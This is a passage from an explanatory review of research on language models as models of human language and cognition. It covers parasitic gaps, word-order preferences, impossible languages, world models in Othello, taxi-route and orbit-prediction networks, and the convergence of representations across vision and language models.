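A learner that has found the rule for islands also has to learn its exceptions. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", linguists say there is a gap after "with", where the person's name would otherwise go. A gap inside an island is normally ungrammatical, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon". But a second gap later in the sentence can make the sentence grammatical, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that same person. Linguists call the gap inside the island parasitic. Similarly, when "and" joins two phrases, a gap in one requires a gap in the other, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon". Linguists call this across-the-board movement.

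Wilcox, Futrell and Levy argued that neural networks learn how question words move, including the restrictions on islands, and that this defeats the argument from poverty of the stimulus for that part of grammar. Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of sentences with more complicated gaps, known as parasitic and across-the-board gaps. They compared the probabilities of "soon", which leaves a gap, and "you", which fills it, after "is going to annoy". GPT-3 favoured the grammatical word in 40.9 per cent of the parasitic-gap sentences and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board ones. The other models reached at most 18.1 and 30.1 per cent respectively. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) repeated the comparison with eight models, and all except LLaMA gave the ungrammatical version the higher probability in the vast majority of cases.

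"Annoy you" is a far more common phrase than "annoy soon", so a model that has learned the rule might still fail the original test by giving "you" a higher probability. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured whether "who" shifted the odds in the right direction. Suppose that after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a model gives "you" a probability of 0.02 and "soon" 0.001. After "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", where a gap would be wrong, it gives "you" 0.04 and "soon" 0.0005. The odds of "soon" against "you" are 1 to 20 in the first case and 1 to 80 in the second. The model fails the original test but passes this one, because "who" makes the odds of a gap four times as high.

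Most models did better on this measure, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J got convincingly high scores. By the estimate Lan and colleagues use, a child would need over 10,000 years to hear as much language as either model was trained on. A transformer trained on Wikipedia, with about as many words as a child hears in eight years, scored 14.4 per cent on parasitic gaps and 56.7 per cent on across-the-board movement.

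They then added 200 simple example sentences to this transformer's training text and retrained it. Its scores rose to 65.5 and 97.2 per cent. They tentatively conclude that the model had been able to learn the patterns but ordinary text contained too few examples of them, as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus would predict.

One reason to be cautious about this is that the added sentences, though structurally simpler than the test sentences, used similar templates, with "I know who" at the start and a word like "soon" right after the last verb. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the second test just by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you" anywhere in a sentence, and the added examples would have taught it those associations. On the first test, the retrained model still got only 5.3 per cent of the parasitic gaps right. The researchers also retrained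 the model only once, and say it may have missed other evidence in the original text that a better learner would have used.

The two tested models that learned from speech to children were trained on only about ten months' worth of it, so their failure to understand parasitic gaps does not clearly distinguish them from children. If 200 examples really are enough, it matters how often children hear such sentences, and the retraining experiment does not measure that.

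More recent models do better. In Johnsen's test, GPT-4 matched the expected ratings on all the English parasitic gaps and on 83 per cent of the English across-the-board sentences, but on only 29 per cent of the Norwegian ones. The test is flawed because it treats sentences like "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, though Johnsen rightly accepts them when discussing the results. GPT-4 was also trained on far too much text for its success to count against Lan and colleagues' claim about children.

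### Word orders the models had never seen

An experiment published in August 2026 gives a more favourable picture of what indirect evidence can teach. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Across languages, adjectives tend to be closer to the noun than numbers, and numbers closer than words like "this" and "those". In earlier experiments, people who had learned an artificial language with only one such modifier per noun tended to choose this order when they had to combine two.

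In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) set up a similar situation for transformers. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase they found with two or more of these modifiers so that only one remained. "Those two dogs" would become "those dogs" in one version of the sentence and "two dogs" in another. They tested models of three sizes on 150 pairs of sentences with the modifiers in opposite orders. The models gave the human-like order a higher probability in 70 to 76 per cent of cases, and the smallest model did best.

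The preference must come from something other than the strength of association between individual words, which is the explanation suggested by the vectors built from word counts in the previous section. Adjectives have the highest pointwise mutual information with their nouns, followed by numbers and then words like "those", so a model could put the most strongly associated modifier next to the noun. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used this measure to predict which order a model would favour in each test sentence, it was right only 52 to 54 per cent of the time.

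It may still come from the text. The filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" could remain in the training text. A model that had learned that "those" behaves like "the" could infer that "those" also comes first. This would be the kind of learning from indirect evidence that Perfors and colleagues had in mind, but it would not explain why the models put numbers before adjectives.

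The models also differed from people in which preferences were strongest. People are usually most consistent about the order of words like "those" and adjectives, but the models' strongest preferences were for the order of words like "those" and numbers, where the smallest model chose the human-like order 94 per cent of the time. Since the models went through the text 40 times, the experiment is better evidence about what the text contains than about how quickly a child could learn it.

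### Languages that no human could learn

Chomsky also objects to treating LLMs as models of human language because, he says, they learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones. An impossible language might, for example, make a sentence negative by adding a word after its third word, whatever that word is. No known human language has rules that count words like this. If a model learns such a language as easily as English, it can't explain why human languages lack such rules. It could still show that English is learnable from text, so this objection is separate from the argument from poverty of the stimulus and doesn't depend on the amount of text.

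Bolhuis and colleagues support the charge with brain studies. When people learn invented rules based on word order alone, a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language, is selectively inhibited. This does not happen when they learn rules based on phrases. But according to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), this finding does not show that people can't learn rules based on word order alone, and linguists still lack a solid theory of which languages are impossible.

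In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues tested the charge that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They altered English text by shuffling the words, reversing their order, or moving a verb's marking to a fixed number of words after the verb. They then trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on each altered version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently.

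Some of those differences would appear with any learner. A sentence of ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so shuffling it at random can add as much as log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits, of unpredictability. Even a perfect predictor would find the shuffled text harder. Reversing each sentence is a fairer test, because a reversed sentence is exactly as probable as the original and a perfect predictor would score the same on both. The 2026 study of reversed English described earlier found that a small transformer had a clearly higher error on the reversed text, but Bolhuis and colleagues cite another study in which LLMs did not distinguish between reversed and normal text.

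Tests in languages other than English give different results. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied Kallini and colleagues' method to other languages and found no stable boundary between real and impossible ones. Each real language was about as easy for the models to learn as its own impossible variants, and the variants were often easier. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise found that models did not separate real from impossible languages when it compared them across language families. That comparison is a demanding test, since real languages also differ from each other in how predictable their texts are. But the finding that models sometimes do better on a variant than on the original language is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that any bias transformers have only partly matches the human one.

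In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell argue that if models easily learn even some impossible languages, they are not adequate models of human language learning. This is convincing if an adequate model should have difficulty learning the languages that people have difficulty learning, but it does not refute the weaker claim that transformers share some human biases. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes to build on that weaker claim by refining model designs until they distinguish possible from impossible languages, then studying what made the difference. Such a model could suggest which biases people have, but Chemla and Nefdt's objection to designs that researchers have selected would apply to it.

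## Whether language models hold a model of the world

Grammar concerns how words fit together, but most text also describes something, such as a city, a game or the planets. A model that predicts such text well might contain a description of that thing, or only a very large number of separate rules about what tends to follow what. Tracking facts about the thing that the text leaves unstated improves prediction, but rules of thumb can predict almost as well, so that training does little to replace them.

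### What would count as a world model

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which they could find from a map of the maze but not from a list of turns.

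*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) defines a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's surroundings and that the system depends on to succeed. In a model of a city, for example, the pattern for one street corner would have to lead to the patterns for neighboring corners. Researchers call the alternative a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, some of them conflicting, whose combined output is usually right.

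World models also differ in how much they represent. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses three levels from Jacob Andreas. A map shows a fixed arrangement, an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) shows how things change over time, and a simulator includes the physical laws.

Researchers use three kinds of test:

- **Probe test:** a simple probe can read a fact about the world from the model's activations.
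- **Editing test:** altering the part of the activations that encodes the fact alters the model's behaviour to match.
- **Transfer test:** the model does well on new tasks that depend on the same facts.

Passing the probe test alone proves little, because the activations may carry information that has no effect on the output. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the fact, or it may compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations. The editing test addresses the first of these problems. The transfer test is stricter, because a representation of the world should be useful for more than the task that produced it. But a model could have the right representation and still fail because it doesn't use it for the new task.

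### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs several squares away. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, with each move given as a token for one of the squares. The transformer received no board and no rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time.

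Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's activations, but their successful probes were small neural networks. Because the moves so far determine the board, a flexible probe might have worked out the position itself from a record of the moves. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed much of this doubt later that year by reading the board with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations.

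This required changing what the probe was trained to detect. The network marks each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose it uses +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc is then +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so a fixed weighted sum can show whether the disc belongs to the mover but not what colour it is.

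The network also passed the editing test. According to Millière and Buckner, when researchers altered the activations to flip one square, the network's next moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a map of a small world. There is no evidence that the network uses this map to play out possible games in advance, as Craik's organisms would. Later work suggests that it works out the state of the board through many local rules rather than one consistent procedure.

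### Places and dates in a general language model

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama-2, an LLM that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They gave the model the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, then trained linear probes on its internal activations to estimate each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. For places, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark called their findings "the basic ingredients of a world model".

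Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which are the same in every context. With the vectors for the words in each name averaged, the probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but much of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered items poorly.

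A high R² can hide this. Suppose the average latitudes of countries have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and places within each country have a standard deviation of 5 degrees around its average. A probe that knew only the country would reach an R² of

20² / (20² + 5²) = 400 / 425 = 0.94,

although it would put every town in France at the same latitude.

Some of the remaining advantage came from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep people with the same name apart. These vectors matched the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 on years of death and a smaller LLM, Pythia-2.8B, on places.

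Llama-2's activations do encode geography, but the model could have learned much of it from word associations alone, as with the map of US states that Karkada and colleagues studied. The probes also don't show whether the model uses these coordinates to answer questions. Barenholtz's comparison does not cover experiments that edit activations.

### Good directions and an incoherent street map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, where they could check the results against the true map. They represented it as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took start and end points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". One transformer trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest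 routes through a map with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

All three models nearly always gave a legal next turn. The first model found the shortest path for 97 per cent of journeys that it had not seen in training. A linear probe identified the current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases.

However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. A tester can detect this only by looking at longer sequences of moves, which eventually fill a column.

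They therefore compared different routes to the same place. On a simple grid, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north. If both trips also have the same final destination, the same onward routes are legal. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route, which would give it a score of 1. The model trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, the one trained with altered distances 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50.

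Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the models' routes implied. Even for the random-walk model, the map had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Random errors alone did not explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes produced a much better map.

The models were also fragile. In one test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With no replacements, the model trained on altered distances gave valid routes 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 64 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, and to 4 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. The random-walk model was far more robust, giving valid routes about half the time even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

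A similar contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on artificial games recognised when two openings led to the same board and handled detours almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise this and broke down as soon as detours occurred. A likely reason is that good players and sensible drivers visit only a small share of the possible positions and routes, where shortcuts work well enough.

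### A good map and a lost driver

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same kind of taxi model and reached a different conclusion about the version trained on random walks. They identified a pattern of activations for each intersection, and from these patterns they could tell where the taxi was with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of the intersections they checked.

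They then edited the taxi's location in the model's activations. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the other's. The model then chose the right move for the new location in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

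The model also tracks the direction of the taxi's destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places. So even in this small network, following the streets and heading toward a destination are separate abilities.

The model can produce bad routes even with a good map because its patterns for different intersections overlap. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections mostly occupy a space of only 244 dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. The pattern for the taxi's true location is normally by far the strongest. But when it weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

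This happened mainly in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. The taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1 per cent of training situations and 5.4 per cent of test situations. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct location, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

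The same analysis supports the original criticism of the other two models. The compression scores in this table measure whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. They come from Vafa and colleagues, and the other figures come from Beckmann and colleagues. The last column gives the share of rides that reached their destination when the researchers tried to force three quarters of the turns.

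| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered by a probe | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The model that was best at finding shortest paths had a poor map. The random-walk model had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. We can't tell these two faults apart from a map drawn from a model's routes. The random-walk model was still unreliable, completing only 71.9 per cent of the rides with detours even with outside help to locate the taxi.

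### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained those paths by gravity, a force that also acts on other objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that can predict orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

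"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a network trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen. To test what the network had learned, the paper introduces a transfer test called the inductive-bias probe. The test examines which generalisations the network makes from a small amount of new data. It does not read the network's activations, as the word "probe" might suggest.

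In one of the simpler examples of the method, an agent moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token is an instruction to move left, move right or stay.

1. The researchers choose the states they want to test for, here the five positions.
2. They give each position a random label of 0 or 1.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
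4. They record which labels this copy gives to other sequences.
5. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, each time starting from a fresh copy, and compare the results.

Starting from position 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A network that generalises by position should always give them the same label, whichever label that is. It should give sequences that end at different positions the same label only about half the time, by chance. One score measures whether the network treats sequences that end at the same position alike, and another measures whether it distinguishes those that end at different positions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

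On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, but the 0.70 was no better than the score of a transformer not trained on Othello moves.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the board often put discs in the wrong places but left the legal moves unchanged. It had recovered enough of the board for its original task, but this doesn't show that the rest was missing. The taxi model trained on random walks also produces similar patterns for intersections with the same legal moves, yet it can tell nearly all of them apart. Training on Othello moves did help with some new questions about the board. A transformer with that training correctly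 judged which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without it.

For the planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of these quantities, and its generalisations had little to do with the state. They also tried to teach it force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

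F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning on some true forces, the network predicted others poorly. A program that searches for formulas then looked for one that matched the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and never Newton's. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

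Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network did not have to infer a planet's mass from its path, which the mass barely affects when the star is much heavier. Within a system, only the distance varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again failed to get Newton's law.

### What stood in the way of Newton's law

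In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to missing inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had given the original network coordinates as tokens rather than numbers. They divided each axis, which was 100 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 bins of about 2 million km and gave each bin its own token. The tokens' vectors started at random, so they did not initially encode which bins were close together in space. Even after training, a linear probe of these vectors gave an R² of only about 0.86 for position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents distance this poorly is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

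Continuous coordinates avoid this problem but let small errors build up, so Liu and colleagues added noise to the training data to make the network more robust. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. To get something closer to Newton's law, they also had to limit how much of the past the network could use.

Liu and colleagues report that networks with short contexts formed representations of Newtonian forces when predicting orbits, while those with long contexts did not. The reason is that the effect of force can be measured over a very short stretch of an orbit. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where *G* times the star's mass is 1. At intervals of 0.1, its horizontal coordinate is 0.995, then 1.000, then 0.995 again. If the planet had continued in a straight line at the same speed, the third value would have been 1.005. The difference of 0.010 towards the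 star is the acceleration, 1/r² = 1, multiplied by 0.1². At distance 2, the difference would be a quarter as large. Two recent positions and this rule are therefore enough to calculate the next one. A network with hundreds of positions in its context can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend the curve.

The bias that made the difference, a preference for recent states, is not specific to gravity and would be useful in many kinds of physics. But the researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose this bias. Their result shows that a general bias can be enough, but it doesn't show that a learner would find the right one unaided.

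### What carries over to large general models

The small Othello and taxi networks make it harder to argue that models of this type lack world models in principle, as Yann LeCun and colleagues do according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. The networks are counterexamples if a world model is a map that the system uses, but not if it has to support planning by simulating what would happen next, which is closer to what LeCun wants.

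It is harder to tell whether the results from small networks apply to LLMs trained on text. Manhattan and Othello have a fixed number of states and definite rules, so researchers can check every answer, but few subjects that people write about are like this. People also usually write for a purpose, so ordinary text may resemble sensible taxi routes more than random walks. But text covers far more subjects, and nobody has measured how these two differences together affect what a model learns.

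Vafa and colleagues tested eight LLMs from 2024 or earlier on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" determine the same arrangement, so a model should accept any further statement after both or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The best score among the eight models was 0.53.

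In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force on it at 10 of them, then asked for the other 440 values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the Sun but not that the values were forces. In their example, the value is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), where its squared distance from the Sun is 728. By the last moment, the squared distance has fallen to 657, so someone who recognised the inverse-square law would multiply the value by 728/657 and answer 0.0000323. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training text of all three, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

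Studies of activations in general LLMs find weaker representations than those in the small networks. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes could read spatial facts from the middle layers of LLMs, but with an R² of at most about 0.4. Replacing activations with those from another case moved the models' answers towards that case, so the models were using the information. But the representations faded quickly, and the models did not share them between tasks.

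A model may also form a representation and then fail to use it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others in which LLMs picked up the structure of a small world from their prompt but sometimes didn't use it when a question required it. Showing the model a few worked examples may help, according to the title of *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. If that is enough, some failures of the transfer test reflect how the researchers asked more than what the model contains.

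A fair transfer test for LLMs should therefore vary both the problem and how it is presented. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) proposes that a model that understands space should handle unfamiliar mazes and do equally well when the same maze appears in different formats.

### What "partly structured" means

One network can contain both a world model and a bag of heuristics, so treating them as alternatives does not fit these results. A network is partly structured if some of its answers depend on a representation that matches the world and others depend on local rules that work only in familiar cases.

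The taxi model trained on random walks is correct across nearly all of Manhattan when the journey is like those in its training. Late in a long ride, when the taxi is far from its destination, the model still has the same map, but its signal for the taxi's location can become too weak to select the right part of it. The Othello networks seem to represent board features better when those features determine which moves are legal.

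General LLMs show the same mixture in reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that an LLM can have a circuit that handles syllogisms on any subject, but that other parts of the model can override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with the training text. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others that found LLMs do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Small networks, by contrast, learned a single method for modular addition, based on rotating angles.

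An average score cannot show where a model's grasp of the underlying structure ends. A model that always fails in situations that make up 0.1 per cent of its training data can still be right 99.9 per cent of the time on similar data. Researchers have to look for such situations deliberately, with detours, altered boards and unfamiliar formats, and then edit the model's activations to find out whether it lacked the right representation or failed to use it.

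## Whether different networks converge on the same picture

Researchers could check the Othello and taxi networks against a true board and a true map. No such reference exists for photographs and prose in general, but researchers can compare networks with one another. If two networks with different training represent things alike, this may be because both have learned the structure of the same world.

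In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained for different purposes on different data, even images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a street and a sentence about it both come from the same street, so the better a network models either kind of data, the more its representations should reflect the reality that produced both.

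### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare networks by which items each one represents as similar. They don't compare the numbers directly because one network may represent an item with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the fifth number in one has no counterpart in the other. To measure what they call mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, they give pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, and count the neighbours that appear on both lists.

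Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2.

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | husky, poodle | husky, sheep | 1 |
| Poodle | sheep, husky | husky, wolf | 1 |
| Sheep | poodle, husky | tractor, wolf | 0 |
| Tractor | sheep, wolf | sheep, husky | 1 |

The vision network puts the poodle closest to the sheep because both are white and woolly, while the language model puts it closest to the husky because both are dogs. The lists share 5 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5. This is no higher than chance, because two neighbours picked at random from the other four items would match half the time. With *n* items and *k* neighbours for each, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1). For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, it is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

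Huh and colleagues compared 10 neighbours for each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision models' neighbours more closely, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. That is still about 16 times what chance would give. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weak models varied more.

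### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but one that also has to name animals and judge distances can't rely on brightness alone. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it. Third, networks tend to find simple ways of fitting their data, an inductive bias that should keep large ones from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in different, complicated ways.

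They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world where each event has one picture and one description. Their learner is trained to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time, and it ends up with vectors whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the observations, plus a constant. Snow and skis have the same PMI in the pictures as in the descriptions, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only descriptions learn the same similarities.

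In a real example, Huh and colleagues counted which colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The counts gave a layout of colours roughly like the one in language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colour.

Most pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that language models' representations were more similar to those of vision models when captions were more detailed, as one would expect if missing information is part of the problem. Even in the idealised world, the learners share only facts about which events occur together, which need not reveal what causes what, as with the barometer and the storm.

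### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of networks can inflate similarity scores. One is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. Width mainly affects global measures, which use the similarities between all items and not just the nearest ones. A common global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares one network's table of similarities with the other's. When both networks are very wide, most items can be about equally unlike each other, so the only large entries in each table are those that compare an item with itself, and the two tables look alike whatever the networks represent.

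Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA score after random pairing as

√(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two networks use. With 1,001 items, two unrelated networks would score 0.02 if each used 20 dimensions and 0.2 if each used 200.

The other feature is depth. Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 100 independent scores would average about 0.125, and the best of 2,000 about 0.134. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but comparing deeper networks still gives more chances of a high score.

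To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find the range of scores the same two networks get when the pictures and captions are unrelated. They then set a threshold that about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score counts only if it is above the threshold, and they rescale the excess so that a perfect score remains 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.125.

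They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not increasingly match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks with the same distances between all items would also have the same neighbours, while the reverse does not hold.

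Two later papers dispute that the agreement is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items. The overlap between these trees generally grew with model ability even after the correction, which they take as evidence of global agreement. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the overlap mostly reflects local agreement.

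Shi and colleagues make a better objection, that the correction itself can hide global agreement. Its threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, even if the real match is between other layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising CKA trend (a correlation of 0.68 with model size) into a falling one (−0.85). When they chose the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. However, these trends are fragile. In another family, preparing the activations differently reversed them for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap.

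### What the names have to do with Plato and Aristotle

Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. They compare training data to the shadows. Gröger and colleagues took their name from Aristotle's *Categories*, which discusses things defined by their relation to something else. Neither name refers to the philosophers' views on whether knowledge is innate.

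Both hypotheses are about what networks learn, not what is innate. The Platonic hypothesis fits empiricism quite well, because it describes networks that recover reality from data, whereas Plato thought the senses could only prompt knowledge the soul already had. The networks' preference for simple solutions is built in, but it is not specific to any subject. Evidence that networks agree locally rather than globally therefore does not favour Aristotle over Plato on where knowledge comes from.

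### How detailed the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, networks can agree because there are few alternatives. If the collection contains only a few cars, both networks will probably list them as each other's neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the number of neighbours at ten but searched for them among up to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

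Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to the change of scale, since finding the same ten neighbours among millions of items is a much stricter test. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap was stable when they raised the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection. But two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the stricter test. This suggests that models of the same kind share some of the fine detail, while vision and language models organise it differently, broadly agreeing on which pictures show cars but much less on which cars are most alike.

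The quality of the captions also matters. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions from the original study and found that recent models with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models when the captions are careful and detailed. Overlap had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but no significant correlation with scores in mathematics. The overlap on good captions exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Better descriptions may not close the rest of the gap, because Koepke and colleagues found little further improvement from captions longer than 100 to 250 words.

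### A shared world, shared data or shared methods

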